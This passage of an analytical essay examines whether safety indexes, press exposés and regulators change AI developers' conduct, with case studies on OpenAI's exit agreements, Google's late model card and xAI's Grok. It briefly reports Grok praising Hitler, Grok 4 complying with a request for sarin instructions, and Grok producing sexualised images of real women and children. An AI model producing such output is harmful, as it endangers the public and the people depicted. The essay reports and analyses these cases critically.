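OpenAI's good reputation for safety is the least convincing explanation for its four charges. OpenAI came second in the index, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar or better reputations and fewer charges.

Prominence probably matters more, since readers already know the maker of ChatGPT. But Meta, with its billions of users, has half as many charges as OpenAI. Comparing the companies' user numbers wouldn't settle this, because those numbers don't measure how well known a company is for AI. Many people use Meta's apps to see their friends' photographs and barely notice the AI.

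OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have each made the same number of sets of promises, so that number can't explain why OpenAI has more charges than the others. The wording of particular promises may explain it, since precise ones, such as the risk tiers, are easier to check. Frequent releases also create more opportunities for charges. The charge about missing risk tiers covers three releases, so counting each release separately would raise OpenAI's total from four to six.

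The monitors' own interests also affect which developers draw criticism. The Midas Project made two of the four charges, and it had already spent much time on OpenAI by then. When it published The OpenAI Files in June 2025, its partner, The Tech Oversight Project (2025), explained why the company deserved attention. Sacha Haworth, who runs that group, said OpenAI "loves to virtue signal that its mission is for the betterment of humanity" while its chief executive lied to board members and refused to invest in safety. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's nonprofit structure gave it a legal duty to humanity, which its restructuring would put at risk.

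Both accusations are about the gap between what OpenAI claims to be and what it does. The boycott research would predict this motive, which requires only that OpenAI claim high ideals, even if the public doesn't think highly of its safety record. Haworth also wanted legislators to become as wary of OpenAI as they are of other big technology companies, which suggests that its size and power mattered to her too.

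### Press coverage

Nobody appears to have published a count of critical press stories about each AI developer, so the claim remains untested on this measure. *Fortune* reported the accusations against OpenAI over computing power, GPT-5.3-Codex and risk tiers, and one against Google DeepMind, but one magazine's stories are weak evidence about the press as a whole.

A useful count would also have to account for how much the press writes about each company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers print 1,000 articles about OpenAI, 50 of which criticise its safety record, and 200 about Anthropic, 20 of which do. OpenAI would receive more criticism, but 10% of Anthropic's coverage would be critical compared with 5% of OpenAI's, so people could cite these figures to argue that either company is the main target.

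Much criticism would be hard to assign to any single company. For example, Axios reported that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, responded to the July grades by saying that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", which could apply to all nine companies.

News coverage of a ranking can draw attention to the top company's shortcomings. eWeek's headline was about the best grade rather than the three failures, and Axios described Anthropic as having come first but received "only a C+ overall". Two articles prove very little, but a reader who saw only the headlines might remember that the safest company got a C+ and never learn that Mistral got an F.

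### Do critics hold Anthropic to a stricter standard?

The most heated argument about this began in November 2025, when a critic posted a long essay on an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. The critic argued that nobody should trust Anthropic unless its governance changed, and urged employees and applicants to reconsider working on the company's models.

The main criticism of Anthropic concerns the race to build more capable AI. Before Anthropic had a published policy, its leaders reportedly gave investors and prospective employees the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it would build powerful models for research but release one only after a competitor had released something as good. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. At least two early investors had understood the earlier statements as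 a commitment, but some employees have said that holding back was only the company's strategy at the time.

The essay also accuses Anthropic of removing promises from its Responsible Scaling Policy without announcing it. The 2023 version said the company would manage its finances so it could afford a pause in training. The next versions left this out, and according to the critic, no announcement or list of changes mentioned it. Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for the next danger level before training models at the current one. It dropped that promise in October 2024 and acknowledged the change only in the notes to a later version.

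Other charges concern Anthropic's conduct more generally. Until July 2024, its severance agreements barred some departing employees from criticising it or revealing that they had agreed not to. It lobbied to weaken a Californian safety bill while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. The critic also doubted that its board and the trust that appoints some directors could restrain management. Some of the evidence comes from unnamed people, so readers can't check it.

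One commenter, who disclosed that most of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, agreed that the essay's evidence was worth collecting in one place but objected to its conclusion. He argued that calling a company untrustworthy means little unless the critic says what standard it has failed to meet, such as that of other AI developers, companies in general or people in general. He also thought the essay gave too little weight to the possibility that leaders had honestly changed their minds, and he would have preferred fewer charges with firmer evidence for each.

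The objection is only partly fair. The essay does have a standard, since most of its charges compare Anthropic's conduct with Anthropic's own words. It also concedes that competitors behaved much worse than Anthropic on the Californian bill and were less honest about it. But it doesn't compare them on the other charges, so an engineer with offers from Anthropic and OpenAI could read the whole essay and still not know which was more likely to keep its promises.

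The critic's defenders answered that Anthropic had made explicit statements and then acted against them, and that anyone deciding whether to believe its next promise needs to know that, whatever the company's intentions were. They argued that a company that asks people to trust it on safety should be held to what it said, even if its competitors said less and did worse.

The Midas Project has criticized Anthropic in a similar way. In *How Anthropic's AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark*, Kelly (2025) notes that the company has tried to build a reputation for taking safety seriously and has made its scaling policy central to it, but he argues that the policy isn't rigorous enough for that role. Haworth made much the same complaint about OpenAI's mission, so critics apply this standard to OpenAI as well.

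Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. Suppose two developers skip the same safety test, and only one had promised to run it. The risk to the public is the same, but the developer that broke its promise has also given people a reason to doubt its other promises. A legislator deciding whom to regulate should care mainly about the risk, so comparisons between companies matter a great deal. The essay, however, addressed people who work at Anthropic or might join it. Many of them chose the company because of what it said about itself, so they have good reason to ask whether it was true.

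Anthropic's influence is another reason to judge it more strictly. It was the first developer to publish a safety framework, and others followed. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated too. This criticism seems harsh as a judgment of who behaved worst, but it's more reasonable if competitors use Anthropic's decisions to justify their own, as Gallagher expects.

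Some critics openly hold Anthropic to a stricter standard, but when monitors put the same questions to every developer, Anthropic usually ranks first or close to it. Critics seem to make their most detailed complaints about companies that promise and publish a lot. The evidence does not support the broader claim that criticism falls mainly on the companies with the best reputations. The two explanations are easy to confuse because companies that promise and publish a lot often have good reputations too, but xAI, which has no such reputation, attracted as many breach allegations as Anthropic.

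## Do public grades and exposés change what companies do?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford and its partner institutions, is the longest record of how AI developers respond to public grades. It measures what companies disclose about their main models, from training data to risk tests. A higher score means a company discloses more, not necessarily that it is safer.

### Three editions of the transparency index

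For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, researchers searched the internet for what ten companies had published and scored them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. For the second (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*), Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the indicators but asked companies to write their own reports. For the third (*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*), Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) rewrote most of the indicators and added companies from China.

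| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the reports | Indicators | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | The original 100 | 37 | 12 and 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | The same 100 | 58 | 33 and 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged | 41 | 14 and 95 |

In 2024 companies could earn points for previously unpublished information if they let the researchers publish it. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. This is unusually clear evidence that the index had an effect, since the companies compiled the information for it. Some of the disclosures took little effort, such as confirming that they had used no human labour to create training data.

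It is less clear that their poor grades in 2023 made them more forthcoming. Bommasani and colleagues compare their index to a well-known audit of face recognition, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that three companies' systems worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, a second audit retested those systems and added two others. The gaps had shrunk considerably in the original three, while the other two had gaps about as large as the original three had started with. The added systems give a rough idea of how the original three would have performed without the first audit.

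The same comparison gives a different result for the transparency index. The eight companies graded in 2023 averaged about 58 in 2024, and the six newcomers averaged between 57 and 58, so a bad grade the year before made no visible difference. The newcomers had had months to read the criteria, so the first edition may have influenced them too, but companies seem to have disclosed more mainly because the researchers asked them directly. Asking didn't always work. OpenAI gained only one point, and five of the 19 companies the researchers approached sent no report.

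Most of the fall to 41 comes from a change in which companies the researchers graded. They added Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney in 2025, which averaged under 22, and no longer graded the top scorer of 2024. The nine companies graded in both years fell by about six points on average, from 55 to 49, and the stricter indicators could account for this drop.

The average obscures large changes in individual companies' scores. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5, while IBM gained 31. Some of the losses reflect real changes in company practices, regardless of the scoring criteria. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published a technical report for its Llama 2 model but not for Llama 4. Anyone could download Mistral's 2024 flagship model, but not its 2025 flagship.

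The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled for them. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain part of the drop in their scores.

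Some companies still disclosed information in 2025 when asked directly. Most signatories of the White House pledges had disclosed nothing about how they protect their model weights, but Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies they assessed now disclosed this, partly because some did so for the index. Disclosure seems to have improved, although the two groups of companies differ.

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared. In October 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame was still reporting the 2025 results in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

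### Why large developers finish in the middle

The 2025 edition covers five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, and all five ranked near the middle. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

The second half of this explanation fits the scores well. Seven companies wrote their own reports. Three of them, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are outside the Forum and scored 95, 72 and 66. The other four are members, and all four scored lower. Their reports left out most of what the researchers wanted to know.

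Developers may have withheld information because disclosing it would seriously harm their business, even if they valued a high rank. Google said that publishing how much computing power it used could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic gave competitive reasons for withholding information on 27 of the 100 indicators. Developers facing copyright lawsuits also have a reason not to list their training data. A company that sees no benefit in a high rank would therefore get the same score as one that wants a high rank but considers disclosure too harmful.

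There is less support for the idea that big companies work to stay off the bottom. They do care enough to contest their scores. After seeing their provisional scores in 2025, companies in the index corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators on average, and their scores rose by about ten points. But Meta lost 29 points in a year and finished ninth of 13. DeepSeek, which is not a Forum member and wrote no report, finished one point ahead of it, so a company evidently doesn't need to protect its reputation to land in the middle. Microsoft, the Forum's sixth member, declined to take part, which avoids the risk of a low rank.

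A high rank may be worth more to companies whose customers read such reports. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to other businesses, and IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask how the developer made it. Amazon is in the same category but scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee openness. But *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, concludes that those that disclose such risks get little credit and may attract criticism, because most others say nothing.

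### Companies that moved in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded companies on safety four times. Its grades have also changed, but it is harder to connect them with anything the companies did in response.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
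| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| Z.ai | D | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F | D | F |

Meta's grade has risen the most. The company failed the first edition and published its first safety framework a few months later, in February 2025. The grade may not have prompted the framework, because Meta had promised at Seoul to publish one by then, before the institute had graded anyone.

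Meta's later rise from D to D+ also has more than one possible cause. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with describing risks in more detail in its framework and with paying outsiders who find problems related to catastrophic risks. But the institute notes that Meta and four other developers published or updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Meta's climb from sixth place to fourth is even weaker evidence that grades change what companies do. A D is worth at least 1.0 points, and every company below Meta in July 2026 scored under 0.9, so Meta would have come fourth even if its grade had stayed at D.

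Bad publicity doesn't explain the pattern very well either. In December 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst possible grades for existential safety. All three suffered much the same embarrassment, but seven months later Meta's overall grade had gone up and the other two had failed. Meta may be more sensitive to its reputation than the other two, but one company's rise of a third of a grade isn't enough to establish that.

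Small changes in grade may mean nothing. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in 2026 because it missed the boundary by 0.02 points. Z.ai has gone from D to F and back to D without publishing a safety framework. The institute changes its indicators and some of its reviewers between editions, which probably explains part of the movement. Tegmark, the institute's chair, doesn't seem to expect much from reputation alone. In an interview about the Winter 2025 edition, carried by Magzter, he said that AI companies "just don’t have the incentives to prioritize safety" because nobody regulates them.

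### OpenAI's exit agreements

An exposé usually makes one specific accusation, so it is easier to see whether the company fixed the problem. The best example of a developer giving way quickly is probably OpenAI, over its treatment of departing employees.

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose the equity they had already earned, which for many was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, had refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

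Altman replied publicly the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and never would, that the clause should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. He also said the company had already been rewriting its exit papers for about a month. On 22 May Vox published internal documents, including some signed by Altman that gave the company power over former employees' equity. A day later OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity and that it released them from the promise not to criticise it, unless that promise was mutual.

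Altman's remark about the rewriting suggests that OpenAI may well have changed its exit papers anyway for people who left later. But new papers would not have released those who had already signed, and OpenAI released them within a week of the first article. That change addressed the specific complaint, and OpenAI had no other evident reason to make it that week, so the article very likely caused it.

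OpenAI's own staff mattered most here, because every employee with equity had just learned that the company could threaten to take it away. OpenAI pays its researchers largely in equity and competes fiercely for them, so it needed them to be confident about what their pay was worth. The public may have found the story distasteful, but there is no sign that many people stopped using ChatGPT because of it.

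The exposé may also have affected Anthropic, which stopped using similar terms in some of its severance agreements that July, after critics began asking about them.

OpenAI left other problems unsolved. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for further changes, including an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. In July the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements could deter staff from speaking to the authorities.

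### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Journalists soon asked why, since Google had promised the White House it would report on all significant new public releases. Google answered that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available, although anyone could already use it.

Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, three weeks after the release. Outside experts complained that it contained very little about safety testing and omitted the results of dangerous-capability tests under Google's own framework. Google published more detail at the end of the month. On 30 June the campaign group PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's office in London. On 29 August the group released a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul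 commitments.

The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for publishing safety evaluations, and to say which governments and outside testers had examined each model and when. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute. It did not publicly accept the timetable.

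The letter can't have caused Google to publish the card, which had already been out for four months. The articles in April might have sped up publication, but Google had said from the start that a card was coming. If the campaign had an effect, it would show in later releases. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with both a card and a report on its framework tests, as critics had wanted. By then, however, Google had signed the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, and California had passed SB 53. For the Deep Think release in February 2026, Google at first relied on evaluations of an older model.

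Google was under less pressure than OpenAI had been. The signatories were individual members of Parliament who had no power to demand a report, and British law did not require one. Google's employees lost nothing when the model card was late. Its customers could have objected, but few people choose a chatbot based on its model card.

### Telling an effect from a coincidence

Companies rarely explain why they change a policy, and they often have several reasons. For example, *OpenAI Report Card* treats OpenAI's appointment of Paul Christiano to its nonprofit's board in September 2026 as a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general already required an appointment within about six weeks. The scandal therefore can't explain why OpenAI made an appointment, though it may explain why OpenAI chose a well-known safety researcher.

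Companies rarely changed what they told investors after an AI incident, according to one study. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. In 1,049 cases, the company had not previously disclosed that type of risk, and it did so afterwards in only 99 of them, or about 9%. Only 1% of all the incidents led a company to revise its existing description of the risk with something specific to the incident.

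These figures cover only companies that file with the SEC, and many of the incidents were minor or got little attention. The filings are also meant for investors, so a company might fix a problem without mentioning it there. Even so, the figures make OpenAI's response in May 2024 look more significant. If companies seldom make a specific change after an incident, one made within a week is unlikely to be a coincidence.

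Researchers can also ask the people involved. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of Ranking Digital Rights, an older index of technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. The researcher read the index's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Interviewees might overstate or understate an index's influence, but they can describe internal discussions that outsiders couldn't infer from a change in scores. A similar study of AI developers would be more useful than another year of grades.

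### A model of media scrutiny

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) uses game theory to work out when criticism should make developers behave safely. Its model has developers, users, regulators and commentators (the media and other opinion leaders). A developer can build a safe product, which costs extra, or an unsafe one. A commentator can pay to investigate or make an uninformed recommendation. Users either follow the commentators' advice or never adopt AI. Each group gradually shifts towards the strategies that have had the highest payoffs.

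If there is no effective regulator and uninformed commentators are right half the time, the payoffs imply that a safe developer earns more than an unsafe one when *x* × *y* × *b* is greater than *c*. Here *b* is what a developer earns when people adopt its product, *c* is the extra cost of making it safe, *x* is the share of commentators who investigate, and *y* is the share of users who follow their advice. Suppose safety costs a fifth of what adoption earns and half the commentators investigate. If half the users follow their advice, the safe developer earns more, because *x* × *y* is a quarter, which is more than a fifth. If only 30% of users do, the unsafe developer earns more.

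Commentators gain reputation by being right and lose it by being wrong, so they have reason to investigate only if the damage from a wrong guess would outweigh the effort of investigating. When few people are listening, developers have less reason to be safe, and commentators have less reason to find out whether developers are safe.

Balabanova and colleagues conclude that the media can act as a kind of soft regulation where formal regulation is missing, provided that good commentary costs little enough to produce or is rewarded well enough. They also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the four roles in single-round games, but this is weak evidence of how real companies would behave.

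Scrutiny is less powerful in reality than in the model. In the model, commentators who investigate a developer always learn the truth, but real ones often don't when the evidence is on a company's internal servers. The model also leaves out the surely large number of people who use AI whatever the critics say. A developer earns the same from them whether or not its product is safe. If they are included, *y* becomes the share of all users who heed criticism. If that share is one in ten, safety is profitable only when it costs less than a tenth of what the developer earns from adoption, even if every commentator investigates.

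Employees are missing too, although they seem to have decided the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. Treating them as the users helps explain why that exposé worked so well. Almost everyone at OpenAI had money at stake and was paying attention, and dropping the clause cost the company very little. Delaying a major release to finish safety tests would cost far more, and most employees with equity would stand to lose from it.

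## What happens when a company ignores its critics?

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. They also took the bottom four of the nine places, but not answering probably explains little of their low ranking. Companies that have done little about safety also have little to report in a survey, and answering is only one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai, which did answer, finished just 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud.

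Some companies have changed their minds about responding. In December 2025 Tegmark, the institute's chair, said that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously. By then, according to Fortune (2025), four of the five American companies were responding, all except Meta. By the next edition Meta had responded and xAI had stopped, so the American total was still four.

### Is the index fair to Mistral and the Chinese developers?

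Tegmark told the news agency AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times". When AFP asked Mistral about finishing last, the company said the index's framework does not suit how it develops models, according to the AFP story NDTV published. Mistral develops open models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly keep theirs on their own servers and sell access.

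Some of the indicators fit open models badly. One indicator is whether a developer prevents people from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse to run such training. Once it has given the model away, it can't prevent the training, watch for misuse on other people's computers, or withdraw the model after finding a fault.

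But a safety index need not give open developers an equal chance of a good grade. If anyone can strip out a model's safeguards, the model is riskier in that respect, whatever the developer's reasons for releasing it. And because nobody can recall an open model, its developer has more reason than others to test it before release. Openness also doesn't prevent Mistral from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. The company promised a framework at Seoul on the same terms as the closed developers, and by 2025 its flagship model was no longer open. The Future of Life Institute also advises Mistral to improve its weak results on safety benchmarks, which test how models behave. Mistral could have answered the survey and explained which questions did not fit.

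The Chinese developers have a better case, because many indicators reward companies for publishing documents, and a developer that deals mainly with officials may not be used to doing that. The institute did give its reviewers a description of China's binding laws, local regulations, technical standards and policy guidance, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Alibaba did better on current harms, where tests of the models count for more, than it did overall, so its overall grade may partly measure how little it publishes. That explanation is weaker for DeepSeek, which did poorly on current harms too.

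As well as objecting to missing documents, the reviewers described deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity", at least as a strategy for highly advanced AI. Alibaba or DeepSeek could answer that obeying a binding law is worth more than making a voluntary pledge, especially when four American developers had just weakened or dropped theirs. That is a fair answer, but outsiders still wouldn't know which dangers the company tests for, or what it would do if it found one that the regulations had not anticipated.

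### Grok 4 and its missing system card

xAI can't use either defence. It is American, it sold access to its Grok 4 model through its own apps and servers, and it had signed at Seoul. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Its representatives did not answer when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

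Researchers at rival developers were among the harshest critics. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had done so properly. According to Futurism, Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that developers, including DeepSeek, customarily publish system cards. Both men worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the card was missing. OpenAI had also released models before publishing their cards that year.

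xAI responded much faster to a different embarrassment that month. An earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised. When users then found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes. So it was not indifferent to all bad publicity. It acted within days when the chatbot's own words became the scandal, but took six weeks to produce the missing document.

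xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. In it the company called the model's knowledge of biology the area of highest concern. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, where human experts score about 22%, Grok 4 scored 60% or 71%, depending on the version. xAI wrote that it had added filters against help with biological and chemical weapons, and that the model answered at most 1% of a large set of harmful requests.

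*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on AI Lab Watch's blog, claims that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it was released. According to the post, even after xAI published the card, the model complied with a plain request for instructions on making the nerve agent sarin. It later stopped complying. xAI may have made the change in response to criticism or as part of work already under way. The company had not replied to the post.

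The post also says that xAI changed the card within two days of publishing it, without announcing the change or updating the card's date. The first version named Britain's AI Security Institute as an outside tester and reported its finding that Grok 4 without safeguards might plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as other leading models might. xAI removed the institute's name and that finding, and the post's author did not know why.

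Critics and European law probably both influenced xAI's decision to publish the card. On 31 July xAI said it would sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Two days later the EU's duties for new general-purpose models took effect, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that enforcement would begin only a year after that. Grok 4 was already out by then, so it was not a new model under those rules. Still, xAI specified that the card covered the versions available "including in the EU", which suggests the company had Europe in mind.

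xAI went on publishing cards after the fuss had died down. It issued xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) in August. Five days after publishing the second, the company revised it and listed the changes, including corrections to several test results. A year earlier it had deleted a finding without a word. In between, xAI (2025) had rewritten its safety framework and declared that it complied with SB 53, so legal duties may explain the better record-keeping more than embarrassment does.

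The company's treatment of its critics did not improve in the same way. When reporters asked about the December 2025 index, xAI replied "Legacy media lies", which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) took to be an automated response.

### The Grok images

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI introduced a button on X, Musk's social network, that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok. Within days people were using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. News reports put the output at over 6,000 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about three million in the eleven days to 8 January, which works out at more than 11,000 an hour. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, cites both estimates but takes no position on the number, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints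 concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). (PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses.)

Dufresne found that xAI and X had used people's personal information without valid consent, for a purpose no reasonable person would consider appropriate. He could reach this finding without a monitor first showing that the companies had broken a safety commitment. xAI's terms forbade pornographic depictions of real people, but that was a rule for users. The companies argued that users were mainly responsible for what they made, and Dufresne rejected that argument.

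The dates help to separate the effect of bad publicity from the effect of his investigation.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 December 2025 | X and xAI start investigating, and Grok's account on X apologises for an image of two young girls |
| 8 January 2026 | xAI blocks such requests to Grok's account on X, and limits image generation there to paying users |
| 14 January | xAI extends the block to the other versions of Grok |
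| 15 January | Dufresne opens his investigation |
| 11 June | Dufresne publishes his findings |

The Canadian investigation began the day after the second of the January restrictions, so it can't have caused them. The restrictions seem to have had a large effect. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, found people in minimal clothing in more than half of the Grok images it sampled from the last week of December. By 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10%. Public outrage was probably a major reason for the restrictions, but xAI may have been just as worried about regulators. Western Standard's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that regulators in Britain, the European Union and California also examined the images.

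Dufresne found the response slow and incomplete. The companies took more than ten days to introduce technical restrictions, and users could still make such images afterwards. X told him it had cut violations by about half, but the baseline was unclear.

Dufresne's investigation brought disclosures and changes that publicity had not. His office obtained the companies' internal risk assessments, which showed that xAI had rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. X did not update its assessment to cover the new image model until March 2026, eight months after the model's launch. During the investigation, xAI also limited image generation by non-paying users of its own app and improved its detection of pictures of minors. In June, the two companies promised him a yearly audit by an outside firm and quarterly reports with evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

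xAI refused the main recommendation from Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, to suspend its image tool until it could show that the safeguards were sufficient. "I can't force them to do it," Dufresne said, as reported in BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. His office cannot impose fines or issue orders, and going to court is slow and expensive. xAI could therefore accept reporting and inspection while keeping the tool on the market. If it later skips a quarterly report, Dufresne will again have to choose between complaining in public and suing.

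### Why bad publicity may not hurt

Customers may not mind if a company ignores its safety critics. BetaKit notes that Musk and xAI have presented Grok as a chatbot with fewer rules than its competitors, and someone who chose it for that reason might see a failing safety grade as a point in its favour. The same person might be disgusted by sexualised pictures of children, which would help explain why xAI acted faster on those images than on its system card.

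Employees may not object either, or the company may have few who would. OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements because its staff were angry, but xAI had only a few people working on safety in 2025, according to the AI Lab Watch post, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team in 2026. A former engineer is suing xAI, claiming it fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok. No court has tested that claim yet, but it would discourage other employees who believed it from speaking up.

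An owner can also gain from a fight with critics. Musk has a huge audience on X, and parts of it distrust newspapers and will enjoy seeing him insult them. He has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and was an early supporter of the Future of Life Institute, so ignorance of the subject doesn't explain xAI's behaviour. A public company with an anxious board might have found the reply "Legacy media lies" embarrassing. It is hard to say whether it harmed xAI.

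The Chinese government is probably the audience that matters most to Alibaba and DeepSeek, because it decides what they may offer at home. A bad grade from an American nonprofit doesn't change that decision. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Z.ai works under the same government and answered the survey. Alibaba also responds to some foreign criticism, and has denied American allegations that it has military ties. Such allegations could lead to restrictions on its business abroad, which a D- from a panel of volunteers is unlikely to do.

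Mistral may reject the standard. The institute's reviewers say Mistral's leaders play down the risks of the most advanced AI. If they and their customers think those risks are exaggerated, they will see an F for existential safety only as a sign that they disagree with the graders, and won't be ashamed of it.

Two of the four companies have also made few commitments that monitors can hold them to. The European Commission publishes a list of companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, which adds to what was already known about their promises.

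| Company | Signed at Seoul | On the EU code's list | Own safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | For the safety chapter only | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | For the whole code | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |

Mistral signed the EU code, which is surprising given its leaders' views. Its signature suggests that a company can ignore a nonprofit's questions and still take its home regulator seriously.

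### Pressure through buyers, investors and regulators

A company that ignores its critics may do business with companies that share their concerns. Microsoft offers Grok 4 through Azure, its cloud service, and found in its own tests that the model was "less aligned than other models" it offered the same way. Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), the listing that customers see, warns of a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass safeguards. Microsoft advises customers to add its own content filters and to run their own tests before using the model in a product. It also refers them to xAI's model card, so the document that critics had demanded in July was of some use to buyers by September.

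But Microsoft still sold the model. A warning costs xAI money only if customers act on it, and the listing doesn't show how many did. Large businesses seem most likely to act on one, because they would have to answer for what a chatbot said to their own customers.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became the parent of xAI and X in February 2026. When Dufresne published his findings in June, SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.7 trillion. Its prospectus disclosed that law enforcement agencies were investigating Grok, which BetaKit says raised red flags. The risk came from official investigations, not from a safety grade. Investors who want a share of the rocket business also have to take Grok, which makes it awkward to punish xAI separately. The valuation doesn't suggest that investors had abandoned the company.

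Apple and Google could in principle refuse to carry the Grok app in their stores. That would be a serious inconvenience for xAI, but people could still use Grok on its website. Apple and Google would have even less leverage over Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, because anyone can download their open models and run them without an app.

The Canadian case suggests that regulators are the most promising route for critics whom a company ignores. Dufresne's office asked the companies how many harmful images Grok had made. X could say only that it had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, and xAI had no reliable way to count the images made on its own app. Estimates from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, AI Forensics and the press gave a much better idea of the scale. Dufresne did not adopt their totals, but he concluded that such images were present on the companies' platforms,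 relying on public data and the companies' failure to deny it. Monitors whom xAI might have ignored thus supplied evidence for an official finding that the company had to deal with.

A weak regulator can still be more useful than none. *What The OPC's Grok Decision Means For Your Organization*, a Canadian law firm's article on Mondaq, argues that the commissioner has "reputational leverage" even without fines, as well as contacts among regulators in Britain and the EU. That leverage may have helped to secure the audits, though it didn't get the image tool suspended. If Dufresne publishes the audit results, outsiders would have their first independent check on xAI's figures.

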